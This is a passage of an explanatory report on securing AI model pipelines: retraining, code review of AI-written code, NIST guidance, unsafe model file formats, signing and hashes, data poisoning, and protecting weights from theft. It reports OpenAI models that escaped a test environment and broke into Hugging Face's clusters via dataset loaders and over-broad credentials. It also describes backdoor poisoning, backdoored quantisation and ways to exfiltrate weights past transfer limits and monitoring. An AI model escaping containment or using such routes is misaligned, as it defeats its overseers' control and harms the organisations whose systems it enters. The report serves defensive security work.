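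If something goes wrong, an operator restores the previous version and records the time and the reason. The old weights may not be enough without the matching instructions, libraries and document index, so Booth and colleagues recommend planning for a return to a previous version "and its components". A rollback also restores the old version's flaws, and it cannot undo the disclosure of a bank detail that a customer has already seen.

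A company that rents a model over the internet can lose control of this whole sequence, because the vendor may replace the model without asking. The draft of SSDF version 1.2 adds a practice on reliable updates. In NIST's summary, producers should preferably let customers control updates to the software and its settings. For a rented model, this would mean keeping a fixed version available until the customer has tested the next one.

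### Why retraining differs from patching

A month after the release, a customer asks the assistant to fill in a sample form and receives another company's bank details. In ordinary software, a programmer would find the faulty line, perhaps a missing check on the account number, correct it, ask a colleague to review the change and search the rest of the code for the same mistake. The assistant's answer comes from billions of weights acting together, so there may be no faulty line to correct or to search for elsewhere. The cause could be a few unmasked tickets in the training data, or the assistant could have looked up the wrong account, in which case the company has ordinary code to repair.

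If the flaw is in the model, the quickest response is a filter outside it that blocks anything resembling an account number. An engineer can write one in an hour, but it will miss numbers spelled out in words and block some legitimate answers. The company could instead train the model further on examples in which it declines requests for account numbers. This also takes little work, but it may only work for requests worded like the examples. The company could fix the cause by removing the unmasked tickets, if somebody can find them, and fine-tuning again from the downloaded weights.

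The payroll company might need only a day to fine-tune its model again, while a developer that trained its model from scratch could need months and a large part of its original budget. Booth and colleagues recommend accounting for the time and expense of rebuilding when planning a response. They also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue the work by other means. At the payroll company, support staff could take over if it still employs enough of them.

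Retraining can also change answers that had nothing to do with the flaw, because the same weights produce all of them. An assistant retrained to withhold bank details may start withholding them from the account's owner. Booth and colleagues want teams to retest a model after retraining it or adding a data source. The team has to compare the old and new versions question by question, because the total score can hide new errors. If the old version answered 930 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 935, the gain of five could consist of 40 repaired answers and 35 newly broken ones, and the broken ones might all be about one topic, such as unpaid wages.

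Booth and colleagues point out that tracing the cause is easier if the company has kept its training data. But thieves can steal stored tickets, and privacy rules often require deletion. The company could keep ticket numbers and fingerprints for longer than the text. An investigator would then know which tickets the model had learned from, but might not be able to read them.

### Reviewing code that AI has written

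The masking rules, training jobs and access checks around a model are ordinary code, and AI models now write much of that kind of code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that the company's Claude models wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. SP 800-218A does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, because Booth and colleagues assume that an organisation should check all code before using it. This rule is sensible, but it requires enough people with time to check the code.

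*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to that time at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools.

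Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5-fold to individual developers' use of AI, and cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half.

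Despite all this, the share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, did not rise. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about security, because a revert happens only when someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change. The share of reverts doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has found or that a developer fixed with a further change. The researchers also looked for such fixes, and found that within 14 days of an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. But security flaws can stay hidden for years. And even if the rate of security holes per change stays the same, a company that merges three times as many changes gets three times as many holes.

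*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and finds a similar decline. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. The drop for the others may mean that reviewers now skim everything, or that this group includes a good deal of AI-written code, since the analysis could detect only AI use that left traces.

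The two studies differ on whether reviewers treat AI-written changes differently. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored changes were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The gap across the 224 organisations may therefore come from differences in who uses AI and what they use it for. In either case, reviewers are giving less attention to each change.

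He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. The median reviewer in their study commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, however many arrived. If the payroll company has ten such reviewers, it can expect about 30 careful reviews a month. It should probably reserve them for masking rules, access checks, the training job and the release tests, and leave the layout of help pages to automated review. Automated review is a weaker check when similar models write and review the code, since both may overlook the same mistake.

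### NIST's unfinished guidance on AI

Organisations that want more detailed rules from NIST are still waiting for most of them. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to one technology. In August 2025 NIST proposed a set of AI overlays called COSAiS. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project was renamed COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change older documents, so anyone searching for its guidance needs to use both terms.

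NIST plans overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for developers would probably be the most useful companion to SP 800-218A. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes mapping the practices in that guidance to the controls in the catalogue, so that companies could build on controls they already have.

NIST is behind schedule on its overlays. It first hoped to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline for predictive AI and postponed the first full drafts to the quarter ending in June. The project page still listed no public draft in early December. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

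The outline in NIST (2026) mostly adds explanation to existing controls. For example, it extends least privilege (minimum access rights) from users and services to models and pipelines. It assumes that an organisation has already implemented the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. A small company without a security programme would have to build one before the overlay was of much use.

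NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is broader and also unfinished. It takes NIST's general framework for managing security risk and applies it to AI, covering the protection of AI systems, the use of AI for defence and resistance to attacks that use AI. The December 2025 text is an initial preliminary draft. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 but does not seem to have released one by early December. NIST also planned to finish SSDF version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but on 13 April its website still listed version 1.1 as final.

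In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a new draft of its classification of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. The planned overlays draw on the 2025 edition, so they may need more revision. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presents the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants and lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. A customer who finds a flaw in the payroll assistant may therefore still have to work out whether the payroll company or the original developer should repair it.

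### What process records can prove

A common objection to standards like the SSDF is that they certify activity instead of security. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took this view in January 2026 when it withdrew a rule based on such practices. Before using certain products, federal agencies had to obtain a form in which the software producers attested to their own development practices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the form to the SolarWinds attack. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) calls the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

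OMB has a point, because a self-attestation is only the producer's word, and even honest records can accompany a harmful release. The payroll assistant could pass all 500 leak tests and still leak every day. At the company He and colleagues studied, an approval without comment would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each change. NIST says only that its practices "should help" reduce vulnerabilities.

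However, OMB offers no data of its own on what the form achieved or prevented. It objected mostly to imposing one procedure on everyone and did not reject the practices behind the form. Agencies may still use the form, consult the SSDF or require a list of software components by contract.

Records also help after a mistake. If the payroll company discovers that 40 unmasked tickets were used in training, the dataset fingerprints show which versions of the model were trained on them, and the archive may hold an earlier version that is safe to restore. Without those records, the company would have to withdraw every version or guess which ones were affected.

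An organisation can test whether its gates work. The payroll company could fine-tune a candidate model to reveal a made-up customer's details, then submit it and see whether the evaluation stops it. It could also plant harmless errors in proposed code changes, with a safeguard to remove them before release. If reviewers catch 8 of 20, the company learns that code review misses more than half of such errors. These tests cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers may resent surprise tests, so managers should announce the programme in advance, even if they keep the timing secret.

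## Checking the data, models and packages that enter the pipeline

The payroll company's release gates examine the finished assistant, but the company downloaded the assistant's base model and software libraries, and it may later add a public dataset. Some of these files run code as soon as a program opens them, so they can do harm long before an evaluator sees the finished assistant.

### How opening a file can run code

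A trained model consists of large tables of numbers and some objects that describe how to use them. Saving it means converting these into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation, and loading it does the reverse. Python, the main language of machine learning, has a built-in format for this called pickle, which can save almost any object.

A pickle file is a small program. The loader follows its instructions one by one to rebuild an object, and some of those instructions import a function and call it. That function might fill a table with weights, but in a malicious file it might run a system command, and the loader will call it just the same. The user may still get a working model and notice nothing.

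Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Even so, *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model in March 2025. (A repository is a public folder that holds a model or dataset and its related files.) Repositories that offered only pickle models had over 400 million downloads a month.

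Models can also come with code in separate files alongside the weights. Some models have a design that the standard libraries don't support, so their developers add Python files that define it. The widely used Transformers library runs these files if the user switches on the "trust_remote_code" option. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. Most are presumably harmless, but a user who needs one of these models has to trust all of its code at once.

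Datasets have similar problems. Some come with a loader script that fetches and unpacks the records. Others have a configuration file with templates, text with blanks for a program to fill in. Some template languages can run code if the program accepts a stranger's template without restrictions. A dataset can also leak secrets without running code, because some formats let it refer to a file elsewhere. If the machine processing the dataset follows a reference to its own settings, it may reveal them to whoever uploaded the dataset.

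### What weights-only formats leave open

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file holds only the weights and a short description of their layout, so opening it cannot run code unless the loader has a bug. The payroll company should download the safetensors copy of its base model if there is one.

Using safetensors protects the company only from code hidden in the weights file. Custom Python code in the same repository can still run, regardless of the weights' format. Many repositories keep the old pickle file next to the new one, and an old script may continue to load it. A safetensors file can also contain weights that someone has trained to misbehave.

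For models available only in pickle format, PyTorch has a restricted loader, the default since November 2024, that allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 pickle-only repositories and found that 15% contained a model that this loader rejects. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load.

PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, instead creates a separate list for each library from its source code. In their test it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Blocking one harmless model in five would frustrate a laboratory that tries new models every day, but the payroll company needs only one base model and can choose another if that one is blocked.

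### Pinned versions and hashes

An engineer who has checked a model and found it harmless still has to make sure that later training jobs load the same files. Many tools fetch the latest version under a given name, and the publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account, can change which files that name refers to.

Pinning means naming one exact version. The strictest way is to pin the file's hash, the cryptographic fingerprint that release approvers also use. A job that compares the file's hash with the pinned one before loading will detect any change.

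Even inside a company, a package's name doesn't guarantee its contents. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 caused the company's internal package cache to store a different container image under a trusted image's name. A machine that requested the image by name could have received the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A machine that requests an image by its hash, and checks the image it receives against that hash, will reject a substitute.

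Pinning a file to a hash protects the pipeline only if the hash comes from a trustworthy source. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated an OpenAI model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added instructions to run a script. On Windows machines the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. A hash copied from that page would have matched the malicious files. The safetensors format would not have helped either, because the victims ran the script themselves.

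The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore poor evidence of how many people the malware reached, and engineers should not choose models by popularity. At the payroll company, a colleague could confirm each new publisher by following a link from the developer's own website.

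Pinning also keeps out fixes. If nobody is responsible for updating the pins, the company will still be running flawed versions of its libraries long after the fixes come out.

### Signatures and a swapped shard

A signature lets the recipient check that a list of hashes came from the publisher. Publishers using Sigstore, a free signing system, log in with an existing account, receive a short-lived certificate, sign the file and record the signature in a public log. They therefore don't have to guard a permanent key. *Sentry* (2025) describes a form of this process for models and datasets, in which the signed statement contains a manifest, a list of the files with their hashes.

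Whoever loads the files has to verify them, even when they come from a well-run model hub. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that the hub's protections do not automatically follow a file through mirrors, company proxies and offline transfers. However, anyone can check a signature wherever the file ends up.

The payroll company can sign its own models too. Suppose its fine-tuned assistant has eight billion weights at two bytes each, and the resulting 16 gigabytes are split into four files called shards. After the model is approved, the release service signs a manifest of everything the assistant needs. An intruder with write access to the storage then replaces the third shard with a file of the same name and size. The table shows what the serving machine finds, with made-up hashes cut to eight characters.

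| File | Size | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed before loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 4 GB | 7c1e09ab | 7c1e09ab |
| Shard 2 | 4 GB | 03f8d6c2 | 03f8d6c2 |
| Shard 3 | 4 GB | e2905d17 | **41bb7c3e** |
| Shard 4 | 4 GB | 9a64f150 | 9a64f150 |
| Configuration | 2 KB | c80b23e9 | c80b23e9 |
| Chat template | 5 KB | 5d17a4f6 | 5d17a4f6 |

The machine first copies the files to a disk that no other system can write to, so the intruder can't swap a shard between the check and the loading. It then verifies that the release service signed the manifest. Next it hashes each file, which takes about 16 seconds at a gigabyte per second. The third hash doesn't match the manifest, so the machine refuses to load the model and raises an alarm.

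If the intruder edits the manifest, its signature is no longer valid. If the intruder signs a new manifest with another identity, the signature is valid, so the machine must also check who signed it. Adding a Python file that the manifest does not list works unless the machine rejects unlisted files. The intruder could also restore an entire old release with its genuine manifest. Every hash and signature would then be correct, so the machine also needs a trusted record of which release is current.

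The manifest in the example includes the chat template, the text that arranges instructions and user messages into the format the model expects. Many organisations sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and similar files, which people often change after signing. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but this is rare on open model hubs.

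Even a valid signature on every file does not show that the model is safe or that it is a faithful copy of another model. People often run a quantised version of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. A third party usually makes this version. Liu and Tsai (2026) observe in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can add a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and sign the result as validly as an honest one. To check that the conversion was faithful, somebody has to repeat it from the original weights and compare hashes.

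Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded enough information for someone to reproduce the file, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment in which the conversion ran. They then tried four repositories that had published their inputs, but could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested from the published information alone. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. Better records would solve much of the problem. Until publishers keep them, the payroll company can download the developer's signed weights and quantise them itself.

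### Build records and bills of materials

At the payroll company, an engineer with signing rights could build a package on a laptop, skip the code review and sign the result. To catch this, the company needs a record of how each file was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used scheme for such records. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record covers the identity of the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. The training job can then accept only packages built by the company's build service from an approved revision of the code.

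The current version of SLSA has three levels for builds. The first requires only a record of how the software was built. At the second, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key. This makes forgery much harder, but a SolarWinds-style intruder who controls the build service can still produce a false record.

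The record also doesn't cover what happens after the build. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that neither SLSA nor Sigstore's log shows which registry delivered a file. This matters when an outsider publishes a package with the same name as one of the company's internal packages and an installer picks the wrong one. The company can prevent this by specifying a registry as well as a hash for each package.

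A bill of materials is an inventory of what a product contains. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover models and datasets. If someone discovers a flaw in a public library, a dataset or a set of labels, the payroll company can look up the affected jobs instead of searching every machine.

An inventory contains little information about how its contents came together. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a bill of materials can record which model somebody used, but not which session produced a change or whether a person reviewed it. Some entries may also be guesses. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) mentions a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so an investigator at least knows where to look first. The same paper warns against treating any of these records as automatic proof that a system is safe.

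### Scanning and isolation

Model scanners look for known signs of malicious code, such as a pickle file that calls a function on a list of dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues got two test models past two leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the lists and the other by calling a listed function indirectly. Hugging Face's scanner also flagged a harmless language model with over a million downloads. To confirm that it was harmless, the researchers had to review the model's operations and read its library's source code, which few users would do.

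False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models are malicious, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Only nine of its about 209 alarms will be real, and engineers may soon stop checking them. A clean result can also mislead engineers, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines how scanners and safety labels affect users' sense of security. Scanning is still worth doing because it takes little effort and stops known malware.

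The last defence is to assume that some outside files will run malicious code, and to open them where that code can do little damage. *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, recommends treating models, datasets and loader scripts as untrusted code. It also recommends processing them on machines with minimal permissions and no broad cloud credentials, each separated from the systems around it.

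At the payroll company, one job could download the approved files and check their hashes. A second job would open them on a new virtual machine with no network connection and no credentials, convert the weights to safetensors and write them to an output folder. The company would then delete the machine. Malicious code could still run there, but it would have no tickets to steal and no way to send anything out. Engineers would have to check that the machine has no credentials, because many cloud providers run a metadata service that gives a machine temporary credentials on request, even if nobody put a key in its settings.

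Isolation contains harmful code in a file. It does nothing about harmful lessons in the weights or the training data.

### Poisoned data that passes the checks

If someone changes the labels on 300 tickets after the company has approved the dataset, the hash no longer matches and the training job stops. But if the bad labels were already there and nobody noticed, the approved hash covers them too, and every later hash check will pass. Planting such examples is called data poisoning. An attacker would not need to break into the payroll company's systems to do this, because customers write the tickets that the assistant learns from.

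Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training data to plant a backdoor that makes it produce gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 malicious documents reliably worked, while they saw no success with 100.

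Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on about twenty times as much text. Only the number of documents mattered in this experiment, whereas many people had assumed that an attacker must control some fixed share of the data, which would make larger datasets safer.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against drawing broad conclusions from this experiment. Making a model produce gibberish is a simple goal, and the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. However, Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that concerns the payroll company.

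Reading a random sample of the data can easily miss poisoned records. Suppose a million tickets include 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to read about 12,000 to raise that to 95%. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poisoned ticket, which is easy if it contains gibberish but hard if it gives a plausible wrong answer about overtime pay.

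Limits on contributors are probably more effective. If the company uses no more than 20 tickets from any one customer, an attacker who wants to plant 250 needs 13 paying accounts. The company should also record who wrote each ticket, so that it can remove all of a customer's tickets and fine-tune again if that customer turns out to be malicious. Testing is a weak defence here because an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

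### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face processes datasets from strangers as part of its service, so it cannot accept only pre-approved files and depends heavily on isolation. In July 2026 that isolation failed to stop an intrusion by OpenAI models that had left a test environment, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July.

The intruders got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. A loader that accepted remote code and a configuration template both let them run commands there. The compromised workers had access to credentials for other systems. According to OpenAI, the intruders went from one worker to administrator access in several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed together) in under 13 hours.

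Over-broad credentials made this possible. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, which the IT firm noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A provisioning error gave one shared account full administrator rights in several clusters. The intruders could also read secrets that included a key for signing identity tokens, so they could issue themselves valid tokens. noze argues that these ordinary mistakes did more damage than the unknown software flaws. The sequence of events supports this, because the flaws gave the intruders access to a few workers and the credentials gave them much of the rest of their access.

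Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the intruders ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets of solutions to security tests, but found no effect on its customer-facing models and datasets. The intruders also had write access to Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with the expected hashes, and they matched. Without a trustworthy record of those hashes, it would have been much harder to assure users that their downloads were safe.

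The intruders first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July, and the security team cut off their network access on Monday. Hugging Face credits its AI-assisted monitoring, in which a language model sorts security alerts, with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. However, according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several systems had raised alerts, but these were not given a high enough priority for anyone to connect them while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be true if the monitoring connected the signals late.

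Responders then had to work through more than 17,000 logged events. Hugging Face used language models for this as well, and says they did in hours what usually takes days. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never went to an outside company. Because the intruders had encoded their traffic, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that responders eventually recovered. An organisation that replaces only the credentials it can see in its logs may therefore leave most of the stolen ones working.

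### Repairs at both companies

Hugging Face closed the two routes through dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution and set stricter rules for what may run on its clusters. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked its workers' access to the cloud metadata service, which had given the intruders credentials. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day, which matters because most of this attack took place over a weekend.

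OpenAI published its plans on 26 August, when some of the work was still in progress. It now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxed code can reach, so that the code can't use them to bypass those controls. Research machines more generally may connect only to a short list of approved destinations.

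OpenAI also changed how it responds to warnings. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided the tests could continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announces that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools. This requirement covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion.

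Both companies had security controls before July, but some no longer matched the systems they protected. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environment continuously, because several changes that look harmless can combine to create a security gap. Some gaps are easier to find, for example by listing every account with full administrator rights and asking why it has them, as noze suggests. This check might have revealed Hugging Face's shared account before the intruders found it.

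## Protecting model weights from theft

Hash checks and isolated machines control what enters the pipeline, but a company that trained its own model also has to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief who copies them needs little else to run the model. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't see how the stolen copy is used.

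RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023, someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the French company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so stronger defences on their own networks would not have prevented the leaks.

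### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also led the RAND study, lists them in nine categories, which range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and military takeover. For most vectors, the RAND researchers found a real attack that had used the method. They included others because several experts vouched for cases that are not public, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was likely to work soon.

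RAND defined five grades of attacker and five matching security levels. A system at a given level should probably withstand attackers of the same grade.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
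| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same states' top-priority operations | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

These grades mark points on a continuous scale. RAND asked its experts how feasible each vector was for each grade and published rounded averages, although most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and some disagreed strongly. Developers and governments can therefore use the levels as a common vocabulary but should not treat them as measurements.

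At SL1, a developer takes the same security precautions as any careful company. Staff use strong passwords and a second login step, administrators install updates promptly, and the office has locks. The weights may still be stored on a file server that dozens of engineers can read.

A developer at security level 3 (SL3) knows where every copy of the weights is and keeps them on a few monitored systems. Most employees can use the model only through an interface that does not release the weights. The developer regularly has outside specialists try to break in, and it runs a programme to detect employees who misuse their access.

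At SL5, anyone who needs direct access to the weights works on a completely isolated network, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Guards inspect devices, and the developer has to consider whether a hostile state has tampered with its chips or recruited its staff. Nevo writes that no existing facility can make full use of a leading model while defending it at this level.

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on SL5, estimated that most leading laboratories were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few had perhaps begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own impression, because companies do not publish their levels.

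### Copies, people and interfaces

The easiest measure is to keep fewer copies. A large developer may have weights in several data centres, on test machines and in old checkpoints, and Thiergart mentioned that some were still on researchers' laptops. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of theft in a year. With 40 copies, the chance of losing at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

With five copies it is about 5%, assuming the risks are independent. They are not independent if one administrator's credential opens all five, because a thief with that credential can take every copy.

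The second measure is to let fewer people read the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights. An evaluator needs the model's answers, and an engineer who fine-tunes it needs to start a training job and see the results. Both can use the kind of indirect access that NIST recommends and RAND calls a copy-resistant interface.

Research into how models work is harder to do through such an interface, because the researchers want to inspect the weights directly. The developer could limit how much weight data each researcher can retrieve, but the interface also has to limit the total for the whole organisation. At one gigabyte a week, a single researcher would need 1,000 weeks to copy a one-terabyte model, but an intruder with 200 researchers' accounts would need five. Confidential computing, which processes data inside hardware that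 shields it from the machine's operator, can protect the weights from the people who run the servers behind the interface.

Anyone who can change the interface can also make it release the weights. Two-person approval should therefore cover changes to the interface's code, increases in its limits and every transfer of the weights to another machine. This follows the same reasoning as separation of duty. Requiring approval slows down maintenance, and in a small team the same two people may repeatedly approve each other's requests.

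These controls do little if someone can walk out with a disk. A one-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket and fills in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. Developers can disable the USB ports on servers, search people entering and leaving the machine rooms, and encrypt drives so that a stolen one is useless without its key. They also have to destroy broken drives instead of returning them to the manufacturer. Seven of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve physical access, including one that involves placing portable devices.

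### Limits on outgoing data

Large weight files are awkward to steal over a network. RAND assumes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, and considers this an advantage for defenders because such a transfer is easier to notice or block. A developer can increase the advantage by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. The time $T$ to send out a file of size $S$ at rate $r$ is

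$$T = \frac{S}{r}$$

Transferring a terabyte ($10^{12}$ bytes) takes $10^6$ seconds, or about 11.6 days, at one megabyte a second. At 10 kilobytes a second it takes $10^8$ seconds, or about 3.2 years. Smaller files take less time to transfer, so the same limits protect them far less.

| File | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
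| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| The payroll company's assistant | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |

A limit on transfer speed is useful if it gives defenders time to notice the theft. The intruders at Hugging Face had about two days before the security team cut them off. At one megabyte a second, a thief could take 173 gigabytes in two days, or 17% of the large model. At 10 kilobytes a second, the weights would probably be out of date before the transfer finished.

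A thief has several ways to shorten these times. Quantisation can reduce weights from 16 bits to four with a modest loss of quality, and the leaked Mistral model was itself a quantised version. The thief may also find several ways out, each with its own limit. If compression shrinks the file by a factor $c$ and there are $n$ such channels, the time falls to

$$T = \frac{S}{c\,n\,r}$$

With $c = 4$ and $n = 5$, the 3.2 years fall to 58 days. To prevent this, the developer has to limit the total data sent out across all channels, including backups, logs and software updates. The limit does not stop a thief who physically removes a drive or an administrator who can switch it off.

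The limit also conflicts with selling the model as a service. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of a million users, at four bytes per token, produces 200 megabytes of outgoing text a second, a stream that could carry a terabyte in 83 minutes. A developer cannot reduce this traffic to 10 kilobytes a second without closing the service, so it has to check what the traffic contains.

One approach is to send all answers through a separate gateway that accepts only text. An intruder might still encode pieces of the weights as text, so a second machine could recompute a random sample of answers from the same prompts and random choices, and flag text that the model would not have produced. Small differences between processors can cause mismatches even when nobody has tampered with the answers. A thief could hide some data among these mismatches, but much less than the full output could carry.

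### Copying through outputs

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without obtaining any of its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. RAND lists distillation among its AI-specific attack vectors, along with model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its responses. Researchers have recovered part of a vendor's weights through its public interface.

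The defences described so far do almost nothing against this kind of copying, because the copier is a customer and the service is meant to send answers to customers. A billion tokens of answers take up about four gigabytes, or 0.4% of the size of the terabyte weight file. The developer can limit each account's usage, verify customers' identities and look for groups of accounts that send similar questions. It can also withhold the probabilities behind each word, which contain more information than the word alone.

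A distilled copy of a model is usually weaker than the original, and the copier still has to pay for training. But if a distilled copy would satisfy most of the people who might want the weights, expensive security for the weights provides less protection than one would expect for the price.

### Cheaper attackers

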